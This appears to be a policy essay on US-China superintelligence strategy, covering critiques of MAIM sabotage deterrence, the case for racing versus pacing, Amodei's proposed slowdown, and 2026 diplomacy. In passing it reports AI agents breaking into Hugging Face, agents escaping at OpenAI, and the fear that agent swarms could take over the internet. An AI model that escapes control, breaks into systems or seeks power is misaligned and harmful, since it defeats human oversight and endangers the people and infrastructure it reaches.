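Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. A government can wait until it is certain that missiles are coming, or even until they have landed, as long as some of its own weapons survive. But a state that relies on MAIM has to act before its rival crosses a threshold that neither can locate precisely.

The Modern War Institute at West Point illustrates the difference with the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949. British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the explosion on paper filters, and even then some senior American officials refused to believe it. The first superintelligence will not release particles that a filter could collect. Learning about the Soviet bomb late was also tolerable for the United States, because the bomb did not disarm the country.

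Mazarr sees a deeper problem in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. MAIM depends on each side being able and ready to strike first, whereas peace in the Cold War rested on neither side being able to gain by doing so. With his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, Mazarr had warned in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state that thinks its rival is about to move its chips underground has a reason to attack while it still can.

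Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give the main reply to these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They say the nuclear comparison was only a teaching aid, and that MAIM is more like American efforts to stop Iran from building a bomb. This answers Wildeford and Delaney's point that the source of an AI attack may be hard to identify, because sabotage that disables a project succeeds even if nobody finds out who did it.

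Anonymity weakens deterrence, though. If developers blame a failed training run on faulty chips, the sabotage has delayed them without discouraging them from trying again. To deter them, a state has to let them know they were attacked, which risks retaliation.

The comparison with Iran also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, the risk of nuclear retaliation, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. In the original paper, Hendrycks and colleagues cite two better precedents to show that frightened people contemplate drastic measures. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, suggested preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the American government considered crippling China's nuclear program. But the United States did neither, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

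### A line both sides can recognize

Abecassis tests MAIM against a checklist drawn from research on deterrence. Together with RAND's objections, it comes down to five requirements:

- a line that both sides can recognize
- enough warning to act before the rival finishes
- the ability to stop the project
- a believable will to do so
- confidence that a state which holds back will be safe

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. Critics answer that a state could approach this line in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. That is roughly what is happening. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describes AI as starting to automate AI research and expects much faster progress within a year or two. A company whose employees still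 approved every experiment would not have crossed the line, but it might advance almost as fast as one that had.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence often works without a precise threshold. For example, American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold.

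Vague red lines can work in deterrence generally, but they help MAIM less. When a power grid fails, everyone notices, and the United States can decide afterwards whether the attack was bad enough to warrant a response. China would have to decide whether American research had become too autonomous while the evidence was still ambiguous. A vague line may make the Americans more careful, but it leaves China unsure when to act.

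Hendrycks and Khoja offer a better answer, suggesting that mild sabotage can itself set the limit. A cyberattack that destroyed a week of a company's work would show that its rival was alarmed and leave time to talk before anyone did something worse.

### Enough warning

AI Frontiers questioned whether spies and satellites could follow a rival's progress well enough, and inspections would only partly remove that doubt. MAIM also has a timing problem. Abecassis objects that a state that waits for automated research to begin has waited until the last possible moment, and that the remaining progress could happen too quickly for anyone to respond.

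The rival may not have enough time to act, although Hendrycks and Khoja think that getting from automated research to superintelligence would take months or years and consider that plenty. If research runs at ten times its normal speed, as in the original paper's example, and the rival needs three months to notice, decide and attack, the project will have made two and a half years' worth of progress by then.

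They add that inspections would let states choose earlier lines. Abecassis had already called this circular, because a state needs the threat to obtain inspections and needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The defender who answered Wildeford and Delaney offers a partial solution, which is to tie the threat to something satellites can see, such as the excavation for a huge underground data center. But the threat would then apply to a kind of building rather than to automated research, and a state that kept its chips in ordinary data centers would not trigger it.

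### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it. Developers watch training runs closely and can restore an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If a similar attack destroyed 11% of the chips in the 290,000-chip training run described earlier, the run would take about 112 days instead of 100. In the tabletop exercises he has joined, the United States and China regularly sabotaged and slowed each other's projects without stopping them, though he admits this is a small sample.

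Missiles would do more damage, but Mazarr and his colleagues doubt that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja's case is stronger on supply chains, which they think a powerful state could block for months or years. This is more plausible than corrupting one training run after another, because the best chips come from a handful of factories. But a blockade would do little about the chips a rival already had.

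Delay is a problem for MAIM because, as Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue, a state that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. In the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier section, mutual restraint was worth 10 points to a state and racing alone was worth 12. If sabotage merely returned the state to 10, the threat would not deter it even if sabotage always succeeded. If the failed project also wasted resources worth 1 point, leaving the state with 9, sabotage would have to succeed more than two-thirds of the time. If the saboteur imposed a further penalty that left the state with 4, a success rate above 25% would be enough.

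A state that can't reliably sabotage a rival's project therefore has to threaten punishment as well as sabotage. Abecassis reaches the same conclusion and finds it worrying, because punishment means attacking things other than the project, and such attacks are more likely to lead to war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races anyway. Having to spend money and time on protection would slow that state down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a fair defense of sabotage as a policy, but it means giving up much of the original claim. Two states that keep racing while they hack each other have slowed down without choosing to, and neither has any particular reason to spend the extra time on safety. Tampering might even make an AI system harder to control, which is one of the dangers sabotage is meant to prevent.

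### Who would dare

Sabotage is an attack, and the victim can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 review of American nuclear policy, which allowed for a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same policy to show that vague threats work, but it is also evidence against MAIM, because it might deter China from attacking a data center or the power plant beside it.

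Missiles would be riskier still. Delaney notes that the United States might not know whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a nuclear warhead until it landed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if AI helps companies fix the flaws in their software, hacking may stop working and missiles may be the only threat left. In that case, better computer security would make the standoff more dangerous.

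Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the bid for superintelligence is the real aggression and that sabotage is self-defense. They expect governments to accept this view eventually, as they did mutual assured destruction, an idea that would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right about that, but a president deciding how to respond to a strike on American soil will care less about whether China felt justified than about what it might do next. RAND's research on preventive attacks, described earlier, found the probability of war low.

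The lower steps of the ladder are much easier to believe. Governments already spy on one another and break into one another's computers, and as Hendrycks and Khoja say, intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to do more. But these actions are the least likely to stop a determined government.

### Whether holding back brings safety

A threat works only if the other side can avoid harm by complying. An American government that stopped its project would want to know that China had stopped too, or that the United States could disable a Chinese project in time. If Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate than American ones, as Arnold argued, American officials could not be sure of either.

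Delaney expects that if China sabotaged American projects while speeding up its own, the United States would retaliate rather than give way. He also thinks that a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI. That second prediction depends on what China's leaders fear. If they fear that nobody can control superintelligence, they have a reason to want its development stopped everywhere, including in China. But a Chinese superintelligence would solve their problem if they fear only American dominance.

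Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence would lead to the missing assurance, because states that could sabotage each other's projects would have a strong motive to develop inspections. This is probably their best argument, since governments have done little so far to prepare for verification and might start if they feared sabotage. But MAIM would then soon depend on trust too. It uses the threat of sabotage to get states to negotiate, and in those negotiations they face the same trade-off between proof and secrecy as before.

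States may also have only a few years to negotiate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the standoff would be temporary, because better algorithms and hardware will eventually let developers do without the large data centers that make a project easy to find and attack. They also worry that states locked in a contest of sabotage would train their AI systems to outmaneuver powerful opponents, which would make the systems more inclined to seek power.

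### How likely it is to work

Delaney combines these doubts in a rough estimate based on his own judgment. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China's attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they would, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that all of this holds.

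The total is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Raising each estimate by ten points increases the total to 39%, and lowering each by ten points reduces it to 15%. One reader of the review put the total at about 60%, but that figure included low-level sabotage such as hacking. The same reader gave only a 20% chance that China would go as far as direct strikes.

The speed of progress matters as much as any of these figures. If AI improves slowly, China can keep up by copying or stealing American models, so it has no need to attack. If AI improves in a sudden leap, China may find out too late to stop it. MAIM works best in between, when the American lead grows over months or a few years, but a government cannot know beforehand whether progress will fall in that range.

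### An earlier line or a sturdier target

Critics of MAIM would repair it in opposite ways. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in one place to train a leading model. States could see a violation and would have more time to respond, and they would be attacking factories and half-built data centers rather than a nearly finished superintelligence. But everyone would have to wait for other benefits of advanced AI. It is also harder to believe that a state would risk war over a chip factory than over an AI about to disarm it.

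Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would then disperse and harden its data centers and keep up with the other, so that neither needed to fear a sudden defeat. Frelinger and Mueller likewise recommend resilience. This approach suits a world in which superintelligence arrives through many small advances, unevenly across fields, as Mazarr expects. It offers much less protection if Christiano is right that automated research will soon speed up progress.

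The United States cannot follow both Mazarr's plan and MAIM. A hardened, dispersed network of data centers is a sensible precaution in Mazarr's plan, but under MAIM, building one would give China a reason to attack before the work is finished, because it would be a sign that the United States is preparing to seize a monopoly.

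## Why a government that accepts the risks may still refuse to slow down

A government can believe that a race might bring war, loss of control and tyranny at home, and still refuse to negotiate with its rival. It can instead try to stay ahead and then use part of its lead to work on safety. This is the most serious alternative to mutual restraint because it doesn't require inspecting foreign data centers or trusting Beijing.

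### Buying time with a lead

In *Situational Awareness*, which makes the case for racing, Aschenbrenner argues that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead if its engineers needed more time, and he contrasts a lead of two years with one of two months. With a two-year lead, the United States could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion while China continued at full speed, and still be 18 months ahead when it resumed. With a two-month lead, the same pause would leave it four months behind, so it would probably not stop.

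On some estimates, relying on a lead is safer than relying on an agreement. The officials in the earlier example see a 10% chance of losing control of an American superintelligence and regard Chinese dominance as equally bad. If they also see a 5% chance that China finishes first even if the United States hurries, hurrying carries a total risk of 14.5%. If using the lead for six months of safety work would cut the risk of losing control to 4% but raise the chance that China finishes first to 7%, the total falls to about 11%. An agreement that left a 5% chance of a secret Chinese project succeeding would be safer still, but officials who put that chance at 15% would rather rely on the lead.

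These numbers are invented, and the result changes easily. If the same six months raised the chance that China finishes first to 12%, the total would be 15.5%, and the United States would do better to hurry.

### Amodei's plan

In 2024, Amodei wanted democracies to use AI to gain lasting military superiority. He now wants them to slow down as well, and gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September. The first is that AI has been helping to build its own successors, which has made progress much faster since about the summer. The second is that the agents that broke into Hugging Face behaved in a way that could be catastrophic in a more capable system. He fears that a swarm of more capable agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

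Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models can, and he believes that an extra year or two of studying them would greatly reduce the danger. He proposes three steps:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
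3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He followed this at the end of November with an outline for American legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), its most specific limit on speed would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) says that Anthropic already waits 14 days before using each new frontier model in this kind of research, except safety work, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

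Amodei rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable" because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, protect models better against theft, and stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists these measures alongside his three steps. He told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down too, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

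His answer to the dilemma is to limit any slowdown to the lead that democracies hold. If they slow down by more than that, he writes, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the proposed wait could reduce the American lead over China. Suppose American companies produce a new generation of models every six months, and the wait delays each generation by its full length. Each generation would then take eight or nine months, and the United States would lose three or four months of its lead every year if China kept its old pace. A six-month lead would last 18 months to two years, and a 12-month lead three to four years. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

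### How long the lead is

After meeting Xi Jinping in September, Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China in AI by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him giving this lead as a reason not to open American AI to China. Amodei thinks the lead is smaller, with American companies rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

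Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index, found at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, also writes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models months behind. Trump's minimum is therefore near the top of Epoch's range, and his two years is well above it.

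Benchmarks can understate or overstate the American lead, because outsiders can test only the models that companies release. Anthropic has put new frontier releases on hold, so the best American models may be further ahead than the public ones. China could also be hiding stronger models, although Qian thinks Americans worry about this too readily. Based on Epoch AI's comparison of Horinger with the largest American site, the American lead appears longer in computing power than in models.

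Whether the policy can work depends on whether the American lead is seven months or two years. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety research, which is longer than a seven-month lead. To get that much time with such a lead, the United States would have to widen it or persuade China to slow down as well. If Trump is right about the lead, the United States could slow down for a year and still be level or ahead. His figure therefore supports slowing down better than Amodei's does, though he uses it to argue against slowing down.

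A lead can also be long enough for a country to dominate its rival but too short for it to make its system safe. At the doubling rate METR measured, AI with a seven-month lead can complete tasks nearly four times as long as its rival can. If automated research ran at ten times the normal speed, seven months would produce almost six years' worth of progress. But safety researchers who need to watch a system's behavior over time would still have only seven months.

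### Whether the lead is secure

If a rival can steal the leader's models, the leader's caution only gives the rival more time to use them. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies, which would give it better access to frontier models than the US government has. Aschenbrenner describes a scenario in which China steals an automated AI researcher, takes fewer precautions than the Americans, and gets through the intelligence explosion first.

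Copying can also be partial. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said many AI companies use distillation. A developer that learns from the leader's outputs will slow down somewhat when the leader does, so the leader loses less of its lead by pausing, but it also finds it harder to extend that lead by speeding up.

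A government can withhold chips more easily than ideas. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites an Institute for Progress forecast, made before the United States tightened its rules in November, that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centers abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggling. The article notes that the effect of the new rules depends on how thoroughly Washington enforces them. If the forecast is right and enforcement is thorough, the rules could deprive China of more than a third of the computing power it would otherwise have had, making the US lead longer and more secure.

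### Whether anyone would spend it

On a visit to Washington, Qian heard from several people that the United States should extend its lead so that it could slow down more comfortably. None of them could say how large a lead would be enough. Qian concludes that, in practice, they seem to treat a larger lead as always better. Some also want to widen the lead by using AI to build better AI, the process Amodei wants to limit. A government that reasons this way will keep putting off the safety work that its lead was supposed to give it time for.

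Competition among American companies makes it still harder to use the American lead to slow down. The lead benefits the whole country, but the companies that hold it are only a few months apart. If Google carries on, Anthropic's six-week delay does not shorten the American lead, but it does not slow frontier development much either. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

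Both OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless given up some time. OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its most capable models in September and asked about a quarter of its production engineers to focus on safety, according to Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador*. Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to alignment, security and monitoring. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead Amodei estimates, so these are real sacrifices. But they are far short of a year or two, and any company can stop making them when a competitor gets close, which is why Amodei wants a law.

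### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a state should not try to win the race, even out of self-interest. They think supporters of racing underestimate how much it raises the risk of nuclear crises and lowers the chance that safety research succeeds. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. They think international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the promised benefits of racing at much lower risk.

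Their doubt about domination seems to conflict with Katzke and Futerman's argument, but one applies if the advantage is decisive and the other if it isn't. Racing still looks most attractive to a government between these cases, which wants the advantage but doubts that China would go to war over it.

A supporter of Amodei's plan could accept much of what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say, since the plan would slow the leading companies. The two sides disagree mostly about whether holding a lead helps bring about an agreement. Wiblin thinks tighter export controls would strengthen the American position if Washington ever wanted an AI treaty with China. Aschenbrenner goes further and expects China to negotiate once it knows it cannot win.

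Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, however, asks how cooperation on safety would look to Beijing if the United States also restricted China's computing power. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that is behind will join a pause that ends with its rival's victory only if it greatly fears catastrophe. China might therefore accept limits on chips or limits on speed, but it has little reason to accept both unless it is promised a lasting halt or a share in the result.

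### What the two governments say

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's alternative depends on what the two governments believe. The security argument persuades leaders who think superintelligence would be decisive, fear what it might do to its owner, and would rather nobody built it than build it alone. Trump has come close to stating the first of these views, but not the other two.

On September 13, the day after Amodei's first essay appeared, Trump said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger and that whoever won AI would win. Before Xi's visit later that month, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After the visit, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He also opposed opening American AI to China, arguing that a leading country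 does not do that. This position is the frontrunner's side of the transparency-security trade-off, and it would rule out most of the inspections that an agreement needs.

Trump's tone softened in November. After meeting Xi again, he announced "joint guardrails" and said both countries wanted moderate regulation for safety, but not if it cost trillions of dollars, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. He then repeated that "whoever wins SI wins". At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, he had called the technology almost completely good, said some bad elements needed watching, and rejected any "globalist" regulation, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

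Over three months, Trump became more willing to talk about risk but did not change his mind about the value of winning. It is hard to tell how much he thinks is at stake, because he uses "SI" to mean all AI. By "whoever wins," he could mean whoever can disarm a nuclear power or whoever sells more software. His objection that rules might destroy trillions of dollars of value suggests he has the economy in mind at least as much as the nuclear balance. Other leading Republicans have also put competition first. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China, as Qi (2026) reports in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*.

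Beijing has been no keener to slow down. Two days after Amodei's essay, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said fearmongering and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance, and called for open and inclusive development. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presents his remarks as a reply to the American executives. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" because it proposed both a slowdown and measures to hold China back.

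Chinese officials do talk about AI's dangers. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks. In Shenzhen, Xi said China and the United States should communicate more to guard against those risks and should make sure that AI always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Neither statement describes AI as something that could leave China defenseless.

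Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". But he would restrict systems that could go beyond the limits of their design or rewrite their own goals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gao does not speak for the government, and he was arguing against a general slowdown. Still, a system that can rewrite its own goals is close to what advocates of a moratorium want to prevent, so restricting such systems might be an easier place to begin talks than the overall pace of AI development.

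### What they agreed in Washington and Shenzhen

Before the two governments' September talks on AI, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged them to discuss ways to moderate the speed of development. The Washington summit had more modest results. The two countries set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua's report of the same agreement, *Urgent* (2026), still used "artificial intelligence".

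Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 that people should always take part in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Bessent counted this among the trip's major achievements, as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) report in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA found no mention of the agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Xi's public remarks about human control were more general.

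Neither meeting produced any announced limit on AI development. Human control of military decisions concerns how armed forces use AI, and a government could honor it while building superintelligence as fast as possible. When CNBC asked Bessent how the agreement fitted with winning the race, he called them two very different things and added that the United States had to stay ahead.

The incident channel could help without slowing anyone down. If escaped agents like those at OpenAI attacked Chinese computers, Beijing might mistake this for an American cyberattack, and a prompt warning could prevent retaliation. On November 10, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would help prepare for verification.

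There is no public sign yet that the channel works. A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Free Press Journal, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported in December that the status of both the dialogue and the channel was unclear. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have met about them in Shenzhen. Gong Ke, another speaker at the Hong Kong forum, said the two countries still have to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

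This is a thin record for an argument that depends on trust, though the two governments have had only a few months. Small agreements can build confidence if both sides keep them. Their failure would also be informative, because a government that won't staff a hotline is unlikely to admit inspectors to its data centers.

### Elections and company interests

Katzke and Futerman treat each state as a single actor that wants to survive. American policy in 2026 depends at least as much on who holds office and who stands to profit as on survival. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want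 the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

Trump could still veto a law. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives even if every Democrat voted to override. A treaty also needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. American policy might therefore stay the same even if most voters want it to change, or change at the next presidential election even if nothing has changed in China. The Chinese government has to forecast American elections as well as American interests to judge whether the United States will keep an agreement.

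Voters may also push for a kind of restraint that the security argument does not support. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Sanders want a permanent American ban on superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman would make such a ban depend on what China does, but a voter who worries about jobs or a nearby data center has no particular reason to add that condition.

Companies push government policy in different directions. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and one of the strongest American supporters of selling advanced chips to China, resigned in November and returned 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied the company's board. In the same month, the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. A government that cared only about its lead would have little reason to help both sides of the dispute over China's access to these chips. Zhou Mi, a researcher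 at China's Commerce Ministry, said Beijing recognizes that different American agencies have "different practices", which suggests that Chinese officials do not see the United States as a single actor either.

The companies that call for caution have interests too. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China to catch up, and it would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the leading laboratories would end up writing the rules aimed at them and shutting out newcomers. He adds that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but does not discuss how to align the officials who could switch it off. The first objection does not show that Amodei is wrong about the danger, and the second is close to Katzke and Futerman's own worry about the few people in charge of a superintelligence.

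Xi also has a domestic reason to keep relations with Washington calm until the Communist Party's leadership congress in 2027. That may make an agreement easier to reach in the next year, but if China agrees largely for this reason, it may not keep the agreement after the congress.

### When the language of security feeds the race

Describing AI as a matter of national security can also change what governments want. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* reports that people in Washington worried about the misuse of advanced AI in general in 2021 and 2022. Their worry then narrowed to China, which might misuse AI or reach AGI first and gain some unspecified advantage. The US government came to help American companies reach AGI while slowing China down, starting with the export controls of October 2022.

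In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, makes the stronger claim that the story of an all-out US-China race to superintelligence went well beyond the evidence about China, and that people who act on it could make it come true. This fits Qian's account of people in Washington who mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and a few examples for the whole picture. Their estimate rests on fear, so good benchmark results do little to change it, and in a trust dilemma such an estimate is enough to start a race.

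The security case for restraint could itself encourage governments to race. An official who accepts its first premise, that superintelligence can disarm a nuclear power, but doubts the rest may see only a reason to build it first. Aschenbrenner expects whole governments to react similarly. He argues that by the time Washington and Beijing take AI seriously enough to fear it, both will also understand that being months behind could mean being behind for good.

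Beijing's reaction to Amodei's essay shows how such an argument sounds in China. The Chinese experts Qi interviewed concluded that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who want to speed up both aim to contain China. That is unfair to Amodei, who says that global pacing requires China's cooperation. But he asked China to trust a slowdown in the same essay in which he asked Washington to keep chips from China, and a suspicious reader could reasonably give more weight to the second request.

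Arguments about loss of control carry less of this risk, because they describe a danger that comes from the machine and threatens both countries. Xi already talks about AI in these terms, and Trump has agreed to a version of them for military decisions. Neither position requires believing in a decisive advantage. But a government that fears only its own system may decide that its engineers can manage the danger, and then it has no reason to wait for anyone else.
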